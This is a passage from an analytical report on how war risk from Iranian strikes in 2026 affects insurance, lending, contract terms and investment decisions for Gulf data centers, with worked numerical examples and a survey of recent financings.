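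Chubb sets the prices and terms, issues the policies, handles the claims and takes part of the risk. DFC helps organize the reinsurers and, with other government agencies, decides which ships are eligible. Applicants have to name the ship's owners and crew, the cargo and its owner, and the lenders that financed the ship. The policies cover hulls, cargo and liability to third parties, though an April opinion column in The National (2026) says they exclude environmental damage such as oil spills.

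By May the facility had insured nobody. Sellers reports in *Washington's $40 billion Hormuz insurance fix* that a ship could get cover only if the US Navy escorted it, and the Navy had guided two ships through the strait. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said in April that the planned convoys had "yet to occur". In November DFC told Al-Monitor that the facility was still unused, although the US military was by then helping more than 30 ships a day. The lack of convoys therefore can't fully explain why the facility went unused, unless that help falls short of a formal escort.

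Shipowners could also buy private cover throughout. In a survey that Sellers cites, 88% of Lloyd's marine war insurers were still willing to insure hulls three weeks into the war, and more than 90% were still offering cargo cover. Insuring a $100 million tanker for one crossing was expensive, at about $3 million, but owners mostly stayed away because they feared for their crews. In June a group of Lloyd's insurers added more cover for the strait, according to *Launch of new marine war risk consortium* (Lloyd's, 2026).

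This makes the facility's record a poor guide to the demand for public cover on land. A shipowner could find insurance and still decide that the trip was too dangerous. A data center's owner doesn't have enough insurance and can't move the building out of danger.

### Why buildings got nothing similar

In its first statement, DFC said the facility would apply only to vessels for now, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Launches $20 Billion Reinsurance Plan to Ease Gulf Oil Trade* (2026). DFC does not seem to have extended it beyond vessels since or explained why not, but several reasons are easy to see.

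The most obvious is oil. About a fifth of the world's supply passes through Hormuz, and traffic had reportedly fallen by 95% when the World Economic Forum published *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers* (2026). American drivers notice an oil shortage within days, but few noticed when Emirati banking apps failed. The insurance problem on land also arrived more slowly, because most policies ran until renewal and buildings did not all lose cover at once.

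Existing U.S. regulations in the eCFR also allow the Maritime Administrator to insure even vessels outside the usual categories if they serve the national defense or the national economy, but no such program exists for commercial buildings in Bahrain.

Ships also tie up less cover than data centers. The facility's limit applies "on a rolling basis", which presumably means that cover becomes available again when a voyage ends. If each $100 million tanker needs cover for a week, $40 billion is enough for about 20,000 voyages a year. A data center needs cover all year, so the same $40 billion would insure only 33 sites worth $1.2 billion each, and one week of missile strikes could hit several of them.

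### Gulf state pools

Saudi Arabia has come closest to creating its own scheme. In August, officials were discussing cover of up to 700 million riyals ($186 million), according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia considering state-backed insurance program for ships* (2026). Private insurers would pay up to that amount for each incident, and the state-owned Saudi Export-Import Bank would cover any excess, according to Financial News' *Insurers also fear the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea* (2026). By early September, the cabinet had approved a pool.

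Saudi Arabia's national war-risk insurance pool covers ships, shipping liabilities and cargo moving by land, sea or air, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Shields Supply Chains with National War-Risk Insurance Pool*. Saudi Re, the national reinsurer, runs the pool, and local insurers sell the policies. A company importing servers might be able to insure them on the way to Riyadh, but probably not once they are installed in a data center.

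No UAE, Qatari or Gulf-wide pool for war damage to buildings seems to exist. In April, when missiles were landing in the UAE, insurance professionals in The National's *What is political violence insurance and do you need it* (2026) pointed owners there to private political violence policies. The opinion column in The National urged Gulf governments to set up state-backed funds before the next crisis, but it was about the strait.

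India's experience suggests that such a pool can attract buyers. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that India launched a $1.5 billion marine pool this year, including a $1.4 billion government guarantee, and that the pool issued more than 1,600 policies within weeks. War premiums fell 35% to 40% from their peak, although much of that drop may be due to calmer weeks at sea.

A Gulf government could copy the Saudi structure on land. If a strike did $500 million of damage to a fully insured data center, private insurers would pay the first $186 million and the state the other $314 million. But Peiser thought no one could place even $186 million of cover on one site in April, so the state would have to start paying at a lower level of loss.

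Some governments hope that Iran will pay instead. The UAE demanded reparations on the day of the April ceasefire, according to AFP's *UAE says Iran must pay for 'damages and reparations'* (2026). In July Trump promised compensation from about $24 billion of frozen Iranian money, but only for the owners of damaged ships, according to Carter's *Trump says Iranian money in US possession will pay for ship damage* (2026). After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a United Nations commission collected $52.4 billion from Iraqi oil revenue for the victims, but the last payment came in 2022, and a developer with a loan to service can't wait that long.

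### Israel and Ukraine as models

Israel, unlike the Gulf states, compensates owners for war damage to property anywhere in the country. It does so under a 1961 law, without charging a separate premium, from a fund that real estate taxes support. Israeli insurers therefore don't have to carry this risk, as S&P notes in Carrier Management. The state generally pays the cost of repair or the fall in the property's market value, whichever is lower. It routinely covers lost income only near the borders, but in wartime the government has extended this cover to other areas through special rules.

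The fund held about 18 billion shekels, or roughly $4.5 billion, when the Gaza war began in October 2023. Iranian missiles in June 2025 led to around 40,000 claims in two weeks, most of them for damaged buildings. A fund of that size is large for apartments and shops, but the total loss of one 100-megawatt AI data center with $3 billion of chips inside would come to $4.2 billion and nearly empty it. A Gulf government that copied the Israeli scheme would need to cap the payment per site or charge data center owners separately.

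Ukraine couldn't afford such a promise, so foreign institutions have carried some of the risk:

- In 2023 MIGA guaranteed $9.1 million for an industrial park in Lviv, far from the front.
- DFC agreed to provide $50 million of reinsurance to ARX, a Ukrainian insurer.
- The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development launched a €110 million guarantee, with donors' money, to absorb part of the losses of reinsurers that cover war damage there.

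Ukraine also accounts for much of DFC's growth in upper-middle-income countries in fiscal 2025, according to the Center for Global Development.

These three commitments total less than $200 million, spread over many businesses, which wouldn't cover a fifth of one $1.2 billion data center. The method is more useful to the Gulf than the amounts. Donors cover part of the losses so that private insurers will sell policies, inspect sites and settle claims. Abu Dhabi, whose sovereign funds hold well over $1 trillion, could cover that part itself.

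### State ownership as insurance without a premium

Gulf governments already carry a good deal of this risk because they wholly or partly own many of the companies that build data centers. If a state-owned developer leaves its $1.2 billion site uninsured and a missile destroys it, the state bears the loss as an insurer would, but without having collected a premium.

The developer's accounts then look better than they should. Full cover at a 5% rate would cost $60 million a year. If the site is uninsured and has a 2.5% yearly chance of total loss, the state loses an average of $30 million a year, but in most years the accounts show no loss. A private rival that buys insurance has to charge higher rents, even if its building is just as safe. The state could correct this by charging its own developer $30 million a year or more and putting the money in a reserve.

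For a sovereign fund with $300 billion of assets, losing the whole site would cost 0.4% of its wealth, which it could absorb more easily than any single insurer could. But the loss would come at a bad time, because a war that destroys the data center will probably also damage ports and airports, interrupt oil exports and lower the value of the fund's other local holdings. A reinsurer in Munich would be much less exposed to these other losses. However, the state decides where to put its air defenses, so it can reduce the risk it carries in a way that a reinsurer can't.

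State ownership protects other investors only to the extent that the state agrees to cover their losses. If a government fund owns 60% of a project and a foreign investor owns 40%, the foreign investor bears 40% of any uninsured loss to the equity. The fund's commitment to the project makes it plausible that it would rebuild at its own expense, but a lender would want a written guarantee.

### Whether governments should offer a backstop

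A state backstop is a promise to pay or share war losses that private insurers won't cover. One argument for a backstop is that accumulation is less of a problem for a government than for a private insurer, because a government can borrow after a disaster and repay over decades, so it needs less capital in reserve. Another is that a state whose alliances make its territory a target should share the cost with the businesses that get hit. Without a backstop, some projects may never get a loan even though they would earn enough to cover their costs, including war losses.

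The main objection is that cheap public cover encourages people to build in the wrong place. Suppose building beside a military base instead of at a remote site saves the owner $20 million a year in power and cabling but raises expected war losses by $30 million a year. An owner who bears those losses will choose the remote site. If the state insures both sites for free, the owner will build beside the base, saving $20 million a year and leaving the public with an extra $30 million a year in expected losses. The World Economic Forum article makes the general point that government intervention distorts the pricing of risk. The objection is much weaker for existing data centers, because their owners can't move them.

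Another question is whose taxpayers should pay. American taxpayers have some interest in the Strait of Hormuz, but it is hard to see why they should insure a data center that Abu Dhabi could afford to insure itself. They would have a better reason if the tenant were doing work for the American government, though Washington could then pay more for the service instead.

A well-designed backstop can reduce these problems. Intelligent Insurer's *9/11-style reinsurance backstop, not direct federal insurance* (2026) sets out the case for the US government to reinsure private insurers of Gulf shipping instead of insuring vessels directly. Under the American terrorism insurance program created after the September 11 attacks, private insurers sell the policies and bear losses up to a deductible. The government pays 80% of the rest and can later recover money through a surcharge on policyholders. Insurers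 that keep a share of every loss still have a reason to charge more for a site beside a military base.

For the $1.2 billion site, suppose insurers bear the first $100 million and 20% of anything above it. A strike that does $500 million of damage costs them $180 million and the government $320 million. A total loss costs the insurers $320 million, over three times what Peiser thought they would put up in April. If the government paid 95% above the first $100 million, the insurers' largest loss would fall to $155 million, but they would have much less reason to care where the next data center is built.

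## Writing the loan and the construction contract

A bank asked to finance the $1.2 billion site has to assume that insurers will cover only a small part of it against war and that no government has promised to pay for the rest. Suppose the developer borrows $800 million for 15 years at 7% and puts in the other $400 million. Equal yearly payments on the loan would be about $88 million. If the site earns $120 million a year after running costs, its income is 1.37 times the payments. That might satisfy a bank in a quieter region, but a bank lending in the Gulf also wants to know who will make the payments if a missile strike stops the income.

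### What a lender normally requires

Lenders look at the tenant first. *Datacenter Debt* (2026), a London Business School preprint on Gulf projects, finds that the strength of the customer's contract affects the financing more than anything else, though it uses an indicative dataset, not a sample of signed loans. In *Financing Saudi Arabia's Data Center Build-Out*, the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal similarly advises developers to sign one strong customer for 60% to 80% of the opening capacity, for at least seven years, before they approach a bank. A site with many small customers is harder to finance this way, according to MENA Startup Digest's *DataVolt Expects Financing for Saudi AI Data Centres Within Six Months*.

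Hyperscalers often sign leases of 15 to 20 years, but they increasingly ask for the right to leave early, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) explains that many hyperscalers also accept triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays the property taxes, building insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. A Gulf developer with such a lease should check whether "building insurance" includes war cover, because if it does, the tenant pays the war premium.

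The lender also wants the developer to insure the site for its full replacement value, because a smaller payout might repay part of the loan but leave nothing to rebuild with. The developer assigns its insurance claims to the lender, and the insurer names the lender as loss payee, so the money goes into an account the lender controls. The developer can usually spend small payouts on repairs. After a severe loss, the lender may prefer to use the payout to pay off the loan, while the tenant wants the building rebuilt.

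Morgan Lewis notes that lenders generally require continuous war cover as a condition of financing movable assets such as ships. If a data center loan has the same condition and the developer can't meet it at signing, the bank doesn't release any money. If the cover lapses later, the developer may be in breach of the loan even if the building is intact and the tenant is paying. Gibson Dunn's *Commercial and Supply Chain Implications of the Gulf Conflict* (2026) gives the same warning about shipping loans.

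Requiring the developer to buy full war cover could cause the default that the requirement is meant to prevent. At April's rate of 5%, full cover would cost $60 million a year, leaving the developer $60 million to make $88 million of loan payments. A $100 million policy would cost $5 million a year and leave income at 1.31 times the payments, but after a total loss it would repay only an eighth of the loan.

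### What each side would like the contracts to require

The wording below is illustrative. No Gulf data center loan signed since March seems to be public.

| Clause | Lender | Developer | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| War insurance | "The borrower shall maintain war cover for full replacement value at all times." | "The borrower shall maintain the war cover available on commercially reasonable terms." | "The landlord shall use all insurance money to rebuild." |
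| Unobtainable insurance | "The lender may waive this duty for 90 days if its adviser confirms that no insurer offers the cover." | "No default occurs while cover is unavailable or costs more than $5 million a year." | "The tenant's share of the war premium shall not exceed $2 million a year." |
| Force majeure | "No event excuses a payment of rent or debt." | "War within or involving the host state extends every deadline the developer must meet." | "War anywhere in the Gulf that impairs the service excuses the tenant." |
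| Rent while the site is down | "The tenant shall pay full rent for 18 months after any damage." | "The tenant shall pay full rent while the landlord is carrying out repairs." | "Rent falls at once in proportion to lost capacity, and the tenant may leave after 180 days." |
| Material adverse change | "Any event that, in the lender's opinion, is likely to harm the borrower's business or prospects." | "A lasting fall in the borrower's ability to pay, excluding events that affect the whole region." | "The lender shall not disturb the lease while the tenant pays rent." |
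| Completion guarantee | "The sponsors shall finish the site by the agreed date or repay the loan, whatever the cause of delay." | "War damage releases the sponsors, and war delay extends the date." | "The tenant may cancel if the site is not ready by the final date, whatever the cause." |
| Reserve account | "The borrower shall hold 12 months of loan payments in cash from the first drawdown." | "The borrower shall build up six months of payments from rent." | "The landlord may spend the reserve on repairs before loan payments." |

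### When insurers won't sell the required cover

A waiver for unobtainable insurance has to distinguish cover that nobody sells from cover that costs too much. In April the owner of the site faced both problems. A clause that depends only on whether war insurance is "available" doesn't settle how much the developer must buy.

A practical compromise is to fix the annual premium budget and let the limit change with the market. If the developer must spend $5 million a year on as much war cover as that will buy, it gets a $100 million limit at a 5% rate, and $500 million if the rate falls to 1% and insurers offer that much. The lender can get more cover when rates fall without renegotiating the loan.

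The lender will want something in return for the waiver, such as a ban on dividends until cover improves. The site would save about $27 million a year after loan payments and the $5 million premium, building a reserve of roughly $108 million in four years. That would more than double the protection the policy gives, but the account would be nearly empty if a strike came in the first year.

Developers also need permission to change their insurance quickly. Al Tamimi's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026), a Gulf law firm's guide to wartime lending, recommends letting borrowers change insurers or amend policies without the lender's consent when necessary to keep cover in force. The guide was written with shipping and offshore projects in mind, but the advice also suits data centers, because a quote for war risk cover can expire before a group of ten banks has voted on it.

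Oil and gas lenders face a similar shortage of cover. MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* predicts that owners will bear more of the cost than insurers, and that lenders will consider political violence more closely when they assess new projects.

### Rent and force majeure

Under many commercial leases in the UAE, force majeure does not excuse rent. Al Tamimi's *Force Majeure in the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that this rule usually applies when the landlord still provides the property but the tenant can't run its business there. If a strike destroys the building or makes it completely inaccessible, the landlord has failed to provide the property and the tenant may no longer owe rent.

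A data center can also be intact but unusable, for example if a drone destroys the public substation that supplies it. The landlord may say the building is still available, and the tenant will reply that it rented power and cooling, not floor space. The tenant probably has the better argument if the lease sets rent by the kilowatt, but a lender shouldn't rely on a court to decide this. The lease should state how much rent falls for each megawatt lost and when the reduction starts.

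If a contract doesn't deal with the matter, UAE law ends any obligation that an unforeseeable and unavoidable event has made impossible. If only part of the obligation has become impossible, only that part ends. Rising costs are not enough to end an obligation. Dubai's highest court accepted the war in Ukraine as force majeure in a shipping case because the parties could not have foreseen it when they signed.

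That reasoning doesn't help anyone who signs a lease in December 2026. In Arab News' *Force majeure*, a commentator named Chidiac calls the contract date "a central evidentiary reference point" for what the parties could foresee. After the strikes of March and July, a developer can hardly argue that an Iranian missile was unforeseeable. New leases therefore have to name war as an excuse and say that it counts even though both sides know of the danger. By September, negotiators were scrutinizing these clauses much more closely in Gulf data center deals, according to Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals*.

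A data center with a government tenant might copy the contracts used for Gulf power and water projects. Bracewell's *Force Majeure* (2026) describes how these contracts usually separate natural events from political ones. After an earthquake, the government buyer pays only for what the plant can produce. After a political event, it usually pays as if the plant were still working. If the data center's tenant made the same promise, the developer could keep servicing its $800 million loan while it rebuilt.

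The definition of a political event needs care. Many contracts cover war "within or involving" the host state, but Oman's covers only hostilities in Oman. A missile that hits a building in Muscat would meet either test. If fighting elsewhere closes the Strait of Hormuz and delays cooling equipment, the Omani developer may get no relief. Kuwait's contracts also require that the government's action or inaction caused or contributed to the event, and Abu Dhabi has similar provisions. Under that wording, a developer might get no political relief even after a direct Iranian hit.

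A developer can also lose a valid claim by giving notice late. According to Bracewell, developers in Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia must give first notice within ten days or lose the relief. Standard Gulf construction contracts often give the builder 14 days, so a builder could report a delay on day 12, on time under its contract but after the developer's deadline. The developer can avoid this by requiring its builder to give notice within five days.

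Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), which covers New York and Delaware law, warns that force majeure relief under one contract doesn't automatically carry over to the others. Lenders rarely accept force majeure as an excuse for missing a payment, so a developer whose tenant stops paying rent has to find the money elsewhere.

### How long a reserve account lasts

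If a strike closes the site for nine months and the tenant pays nothing, the developer will owe the bank about $66 million over that time. A reserve of six months' payments would cover $44 million, leaving a $22 million shortfall. A 12-month reserve would cover the whole period with $22 million left over. Given AWS's long outages, a six-month reserve looks too small for the Gulf.

If the developer's investors expect a 12% return and the reserve account earns 4%, adding $44 million to the reserve costs them about $3.5 million a year. That is less than the $6 million premium to insure a year's rent against war, and the reserve can be used after any kind of interruption. But it holds much less than a year's rent and can't also pay for rebuilding.

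If a long closure leads to termination, the lender turns to any compensation the tenant or government owes. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns in *Middle East conflict: the lender risks of force majeure* that a payment that appears to protect the debt may still fall short if it leaves out some financing costs or allows broad deductions. For example, if the loan and the payment are both $800 million, a $40 million deduction for unfinished repairs would leave the lender $40 million short before interest.

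### Delays during construction

A site struck before it opens has no rent coming in yet. Alvarez & Marsal advises developers to get a fixed price and completion date from the builder, with delay damages large enough to cover loan payments and lost rent, but war normally suspends those damages.

Most Gulf construction contracts follow forms published by FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers. In *Force Majeure in Gulf Construction Contracts* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding says builders in the region usually get extra time but not extra money after a force majeure event, although some contracts cover costs after a political event. Either side may be able to terminate after 84 continuous days of disruption, or 140 days in total from the same cause.

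Interest on the loan keeps accruing while work is stopped. If the developer has drawn $600 million at 8%, an 84-day stoppage costs about $11 million in interest. The builder doesn't owe that money and the tenant hasn't moved in, so the loan needs a contingency budget for it or the sponsors have to pay. The developer should also make sure that the tenant can't cancel before the builder can finish. If the lease lets the tenant leave after a 90-day delay but the construction contract allows 140 days of interruptions, the tenant could cancel while the builder is still within its allowed time.

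A completion guarantee makes the sponsors responsible for this gap, so its value depends on whether they can pay. In October, Humain sought bids to build a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh for about $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain's owners, Saudi Aramco and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign fund, could honor a guarantee of that size. A developer whose only asset is the damaged site would be unable to pay, however strictly the guarantee was worded.

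Building in stages reduces the sum at risk. Alvarez & Marsal recommends installing power and cooling equipment only as customers sign, mainly so that the developer doesn't borrow for empty halls. Staging also means that a strike in the second year would hit a partly equipped building, and the lender could then decide whether to pay for the rest.

### Material adverse change and the right to stop lending

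A material adverse change clause allows a lender to act if the borrower's position gets much worse, even if the borrower has made every payment. Squire Patton Boggs' *Credit Documentation in Conflict* explains that under English law, which governs many Gulf loans, the lender has to prove a serious and lasting deterioration in that borrower's own position. General market turmoil is ordinarily not enough, so a war in the region doesn't by itself entitle the lender to demand repayment.

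The lender also can't rely on circumstances it knew about when it signed, unless they have since worsened in a materially different way. A bank that signed in January could argue that direct missile attacks on data centers were new, but one that signed in May would struggle to argue that about the July strikes. The war therefore weakens this protection for every new loan, just as it weakens the developer's claim that a strike was unforeseeable.

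A clause based on the lender's opinion is easier for the lender to use. In one 2013 case, the lender needed only an honest and rational belief that harm was likely. Developers prefer a test based on their accounts. Strong borrowers sometimes exclude events that affect a whole industry, and lenders then ask for an exception where the borrower suffers more than its competitors. That exception could apply if a site in Bahrain leased to an American cloud company closed while local operators nearby stayed open.

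The right to refuse the next installment may be more useful to the bank than the right to demand repayment. Borrowers usually have to confirm before each installment that no material adverse change has occurred. If the developer has drawn $300 million of an $800 million loan, the bank can withhold the other $500 million by showing that this confirmation is unreliable. A refusal can stop construction, so a bank that wrongly refuses may owe the developer damages.

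Specific triggers would be fairer to both sides. Al Tamimi's lending guide recommends measurable thresholds and time to fix the problem. For a Gulf data center, the loan could let the bank pause funding if war cover lapses for 60 days or a strike takes a quarter of the site's capacity offline. The bank would then have to resume funding once the developer restores the lost cover or capacity.

### Turning the risk into an interest rate

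The lender can charge for whatever war risk remains after these clauses. Suppose it makes a one-year loan. Let *r* be the yield it would accept on a safe loan, *h* the chance of a strike during the year, and *L* the share of the debt, including interest, that it would lose after a strike. If it charges a yield *y*, it receives 1 + *y* for each dollar lent in a year without a strike and (1 − *L*)(1 + *y*) in a year with one. The average is (1 + *y*)(1 − *hL*). Setting that equal to the safe return of 1 + *r* gives:

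break-even yield = (1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *hL*) − 1

For example, if *r* = 7%, *h* = 2% and *L* = 60%, the break-even yield is 1.07 ÷ 0.988 − 1, or 8.3%, so the risk premium is 1.3 percentage points.

| Yearly chance of a strike | Risk premium if the lender loses 30% | If it loses 60% | If it loses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 2% | 0.6 points | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
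| 5% | 1.6 points | 3.3 points | 5.0 points |

This compensates the lender only for its average loss. A bank with many Gulf loans would want more, because one war could damage several of its borrowers.

If the annual chance of a strike stays constant, the bank can charge the same premium in each year of a longer loan. If the bank expects a 5% chance in the first year and 1% in each of the next nine, the average is 1.4% a year, and the premium on a ten-year loan is about 0.9 points. This partly explains why a long-term lender might charge a lower premium than a one-year lender during a war, although the bank has the most money at stake in the early years, when the risk is highest.

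An extra 1.3 percentage points of interest would raise the yearly payments on the $800 million loan from $88 million to $95 million, and the site's income would then be 1.26 times the payments. With a 5% chance of a strike and a 90% loss, the lender would need to charge 12%. The payments would then be about $117 million, almost all of the site's income. Above roughly that rate, charging more doesn't make the loan safer because the site can't pay it, so the lender has to lend less or decline.

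The formula also gives the value of insurance to the lender. Without insurance, a 60% loss on an $800 million loan is $480 million. If a $100 million policy reduces that loss to $380 million, the risk premium falls from 1.3 points to about 1.0. This saves the developer $2.2 million a year, but the policy costs $5 million. Full cover would save at most $10.4 million in interest and cost $60 million. At these prices, the interest saved isn't enough on its own to justify war cover, though the policy also pays after smaller strikes that would hurt the developer but not the bank.

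### How the formula compares with Gulf bond yields

No bank seems to have published the interest margin on a Gulf data center loan made since March, but bond yields give a rough comparison. An index of bonds from the six Gulf monarchies yielded roughly 1 percentage point more than safe American debt before the war, 1.26 points more in March and 0.89 points more by June, according to Fitch figures in Fortune (2026). Arab News' *GCC investment-grade debt spreads return to pre-war levels, Fitch says* (2026) reported in June that the extra yield on investment-grade Gulf debt had returned to pre-war levels.

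Weaker borrowers paid much more. Yields on high-yield sukuk (Islamic bonds) rose 1.94 percentage points in a month to 7.76% in late March, according to Arab News' *GCC debt spreads hit 5-year high as Iran war rattles markets*. EnterpriseAM reported in April that the extra yield on Gulf companies' bonds had risen 0.67 percentage points since the start of the year.

If each rise were entirely payment for the risk of a strike that costs the lender 60%, the formula would imply these yearly chances:

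| Measure | Rise | Implied yearly chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf bond index, to March | 0.26 points | 0.4% |
| Gulf company bonds, January to April | 0.67 points | 1.0% |
| High-yield sukuk, one month to late March | 1.94 points | 3.0% |

The illustrative 1.3 points is five times the rise in the main index but smaller than the rise for risky borrowers. That is plausible for a single-site developer, because many of the bonds in the main index come from governments and large banks, which can keep paying after a single missile strike. The implied chances are still rough, since bond yields also respond to oil income and, for sukuk, to American interest rates. All three figures predate the July strikes.

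Alvarez & Marsal estimates that a Saudi data center developer can save 0.5 to 1 percentage point on its financing by making banks and private lenders compete. A developer that negotiates badly could therefore lose almost as much as the war would add to its costs.

### Khazna, Humain and other financings

Khazna's $2.62 billion loan is the largest recent bank financing for a Gulf data center developer. W.Media's *Khazna Data Centers secures over US$ 2 billion for global expansion* (2025) reported it on 3 September 2025. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and First Abu Dhabi Bank are providing the loan for up to ten years. MEED says it will help fund two data centers in Abu Dhabi, one in Dubai and one in Ajman. Because the loan predates the war, it is evidence of what local banks would do before March but not of their current views.

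| Date | Borrower or project | Sum | Source of money | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Khazna | $2.62 billion | Two Abu Dhabi banks | Up to ten years |
| June 2026, expected | DataVolt, Riyadh East | About $500 million project cost | Banks, for about three-quarters | Humain takes 36 of 44 megawatts |
| September 2026, planned | Humain fund | $2.5 billion at first | Global and Saudi investors | Not a loan, no closing reported |
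| November 2026 | Humain | Up to $667 million | Saudi National Infrastructure Fund | Price and length undisclosed |

The November agreement is the clearest deal signed since March. Saudi Arabia's state-backed National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) agreed to provide up to 2.5 billion riyals, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides this into $293 million for AI chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for substations and grid connections that could serve up to a gigawatt.

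These sums are maximums, and neither side has disclosed how much Humain has drawn. They equal just over half of the $1.2 billion in a non-binding plan that the two announced in January, before the war (Arab News, *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure*, 2026). The deal is also weak evidence of how private lenders view war risk, because a state fund is lending to a company owned by PIF (51%) and Aramco (49%). Under its published rules, Infra asks for customers, signed or in advanced talks, for only half of a project's capacity, which is less than Alvarez & Marsal recommends for a bank loan.

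Humain's planned $2.5 billion raise, which Fattah and colleagues reported in September, would test outside investors more directly. Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* reports that the money would go into a fund for 250 megawatts of data centers that Humain is building with Al Moammar Information Systems, and that the capacity could later grow to a gigawatt. At Alvarez & Marsal's benchmark of $11 million to $14 million per megawatt, the first 250 megawatts would cost $2.75 billion to $3.5 billion excluding chips, so the fund could pay for most of it without debt.

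Humain's fundraising has causes besides the war. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that PIF has told its companies to rely less on state money. Humain was also already planning a stock market listing in 2025.

The financing for DataVolt's Riyadh East project is closer to an ordinary project loan. Alvarez & Marsal reported that DataVolt expected to complete it after Humain agreed to take more than 80% of the site. DataVolt has also arranged 12-year project finance of up to $150 million in Tashkent. It wants to use that model in Saudi Arabia, where lenders would also have to consider the risk of Iranian missile strikes.

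### War risk and the limits of local banks

Saudi developers could struggle to borrow enough even in peacetime. In Alvarez & Marsal's base case, Saudi Arabia adds about 620 megawatts of capacity by 2030 at a cost of $7 billion to $9 billion. If lenders provide 50% to 75% of the money, developers need $3.5 billion to $7 billion of debt, although that is less than 1% of Saudi banks' lending to the private sector.

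If developers deliver half of their announced capacity, or 2.5 to 3 gigawatts, the cost rises to $28 billion to $42 billion and the debt to $14 billion to $32 billion. The estimate is based on capacity, building costs and the share that lenders provide, with no adjustment for war. Saudi banks have never assembled that much debt for data centers, and they also have to consider $100 billion to $150 billion of other projects in the government's development plan. Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026) likewise describes the upper debt figure as probably more than the kingdom's banks would be willing to assemble on their own.

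In June, ten Saudi and regional banks lent 12 billion riyals ($3.2 billion) for 15 years to Riyadh's King Abdullah Financial District, according to MEED's *KAFD secures SR12bn of debt to fund future development* (2026). This loan for another kind of property helps separate the two problems, as the war evidently hadn't stopped local banks from making long loans on Riyadh property. The base case for data centers would require one or two loans of that size, and the larger case would require four to ten.

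War risk makes the local limit harder to get around, because the rest of the money has to come from abroad. In March, an international banker said that most banks were concentrating on nearly finished deals and that pricing new ones could be very challenging, according to ION Analytics' *Iran war forces Gulf infra investors to tackle new risks*. IFR's *APAC lenders hit pause on Middle Eastern loans* reported that some smaller Chinese banks refused new Gulf borrowers. The war was not the only reason for one Hong Kong banker quoted in that article, who said the bank would tighten its limits "after a record 2025".

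Other Gulf companies were competing for the same loans. Bond sales in the region fell from $10 billion in February to $1.7 billion in March, and companies turned to banks instead, according to EnterpriseAM. That spring, a bank might have had no room to lend to a data center developer even if the developer's site was safe.

A bank that has reached its limit for one borrower or industry won't lend more at any rate, so developers then need foreign banks, bond investors or more of their own money. If war risk were the only obstacle, Saudi developers could borrow by paying the extra 1.3 points, which would cost $180 million to $420 million a year on $14 billion to $32 billion of debt. In November, *Project financiers hold the line* (Gavin, 2026) described Gulf lenders as dealing with both the conflict and tighter credit limits.

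### The UAE central bank's support

By the end of March, the UAE central bank had approved a package to keep banks lending. It gives them easier access to dirhams and dollars, relaxes rules on how much ready cash and stable funding they must hold, and temporarily releases two capital buffers. Banks may also delay classifying war-affected loans as troubled. The central bank asked them to continue providing finance, according to S&P Global's *Middle East war ratchets up real estate risks for UAE banks* (2026).

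The delay in classification may be the most useful part for a data center developer. If a strike stops the rent for six months, the bank can postpone some payments without immediately reporting the loan as bad. The capital release also lets the bank make new loans that its buffers would otherwise have prevented.

But the package doesn't pay for damage. If a missile destroys the site and the bank recovers 40% of its $800 million, it still loses $480 million, and cheaper access to dollars only gives it more time to absorb the loss. Analysts told S&P Global they expected lenders to become more selective despite the support. At the end of 2025, real estate already made up about a quarter of loans at First Abu Dhabi Bank, one of Khazna's two lenders.

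Fitch expects project spending to keep Middle Eastern banks lending in 2027, but it also expects pressure on their margins, loan quality and cash while the conflict remains unresolved, according to MEED's *Project pipelines to sustain GCC bank lending* (2026).

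## Deciding whether to build, wait or go elsewhere

Little war cover is for sale and banks set conditions on their loans, but an investor can still build in the Gulf, wait until the danger is clearer, or invest in another region. Companies made all three choices in 2026. Their public statements are weak evidence of which they chose, because a company can easily confirm a plan and then delay every building in it. Construction spending is better evidence, although much of it results from decisions made before the war.

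| Investor | What it did after March | Evidence of money spent | Still only a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure DC | Paused new investment decisions | A 20-megawatt building in Abu Dhabi, open before the war | 7 more megawatts there, 57.6 in Riyadh |
| Brookfield and Qatar's sovereign fund | Kept their partnership | None published | $20 billion |
| Khazna | Kept building in Abu Dhabi | Two buildings for the first 200 megawatts | About 4 gigawatts beyond the first phase |
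| Amazon | Kept its Saudi launch date | Some unknown part of $5.3 billion | Up to 50 megawatts with Humain by 2028 |
| Microsoft | Kept its Saudi launch date | Three sites, complete since 2024 | New spending in several Gulf states |

### What the five investors did

Pure Data Centres Group (Pure DC) builds and runs data centers for hyperscalers. After shrapnel damaged its Abu Dhabi site, its chief executive, Gary Wojtaszek, told CNBC that the company had paused investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*. On 27 April Pure DC announced that it remained "deeply committed" to the region and that the utility TAQA had approved increasing the Abu Dhabi site's capacity from 41 to 48 megawatts. *Drone strikes on data centers spook Big Tech, halting Middle East projects* (2026) identifies this as the site the shrapnel hit.

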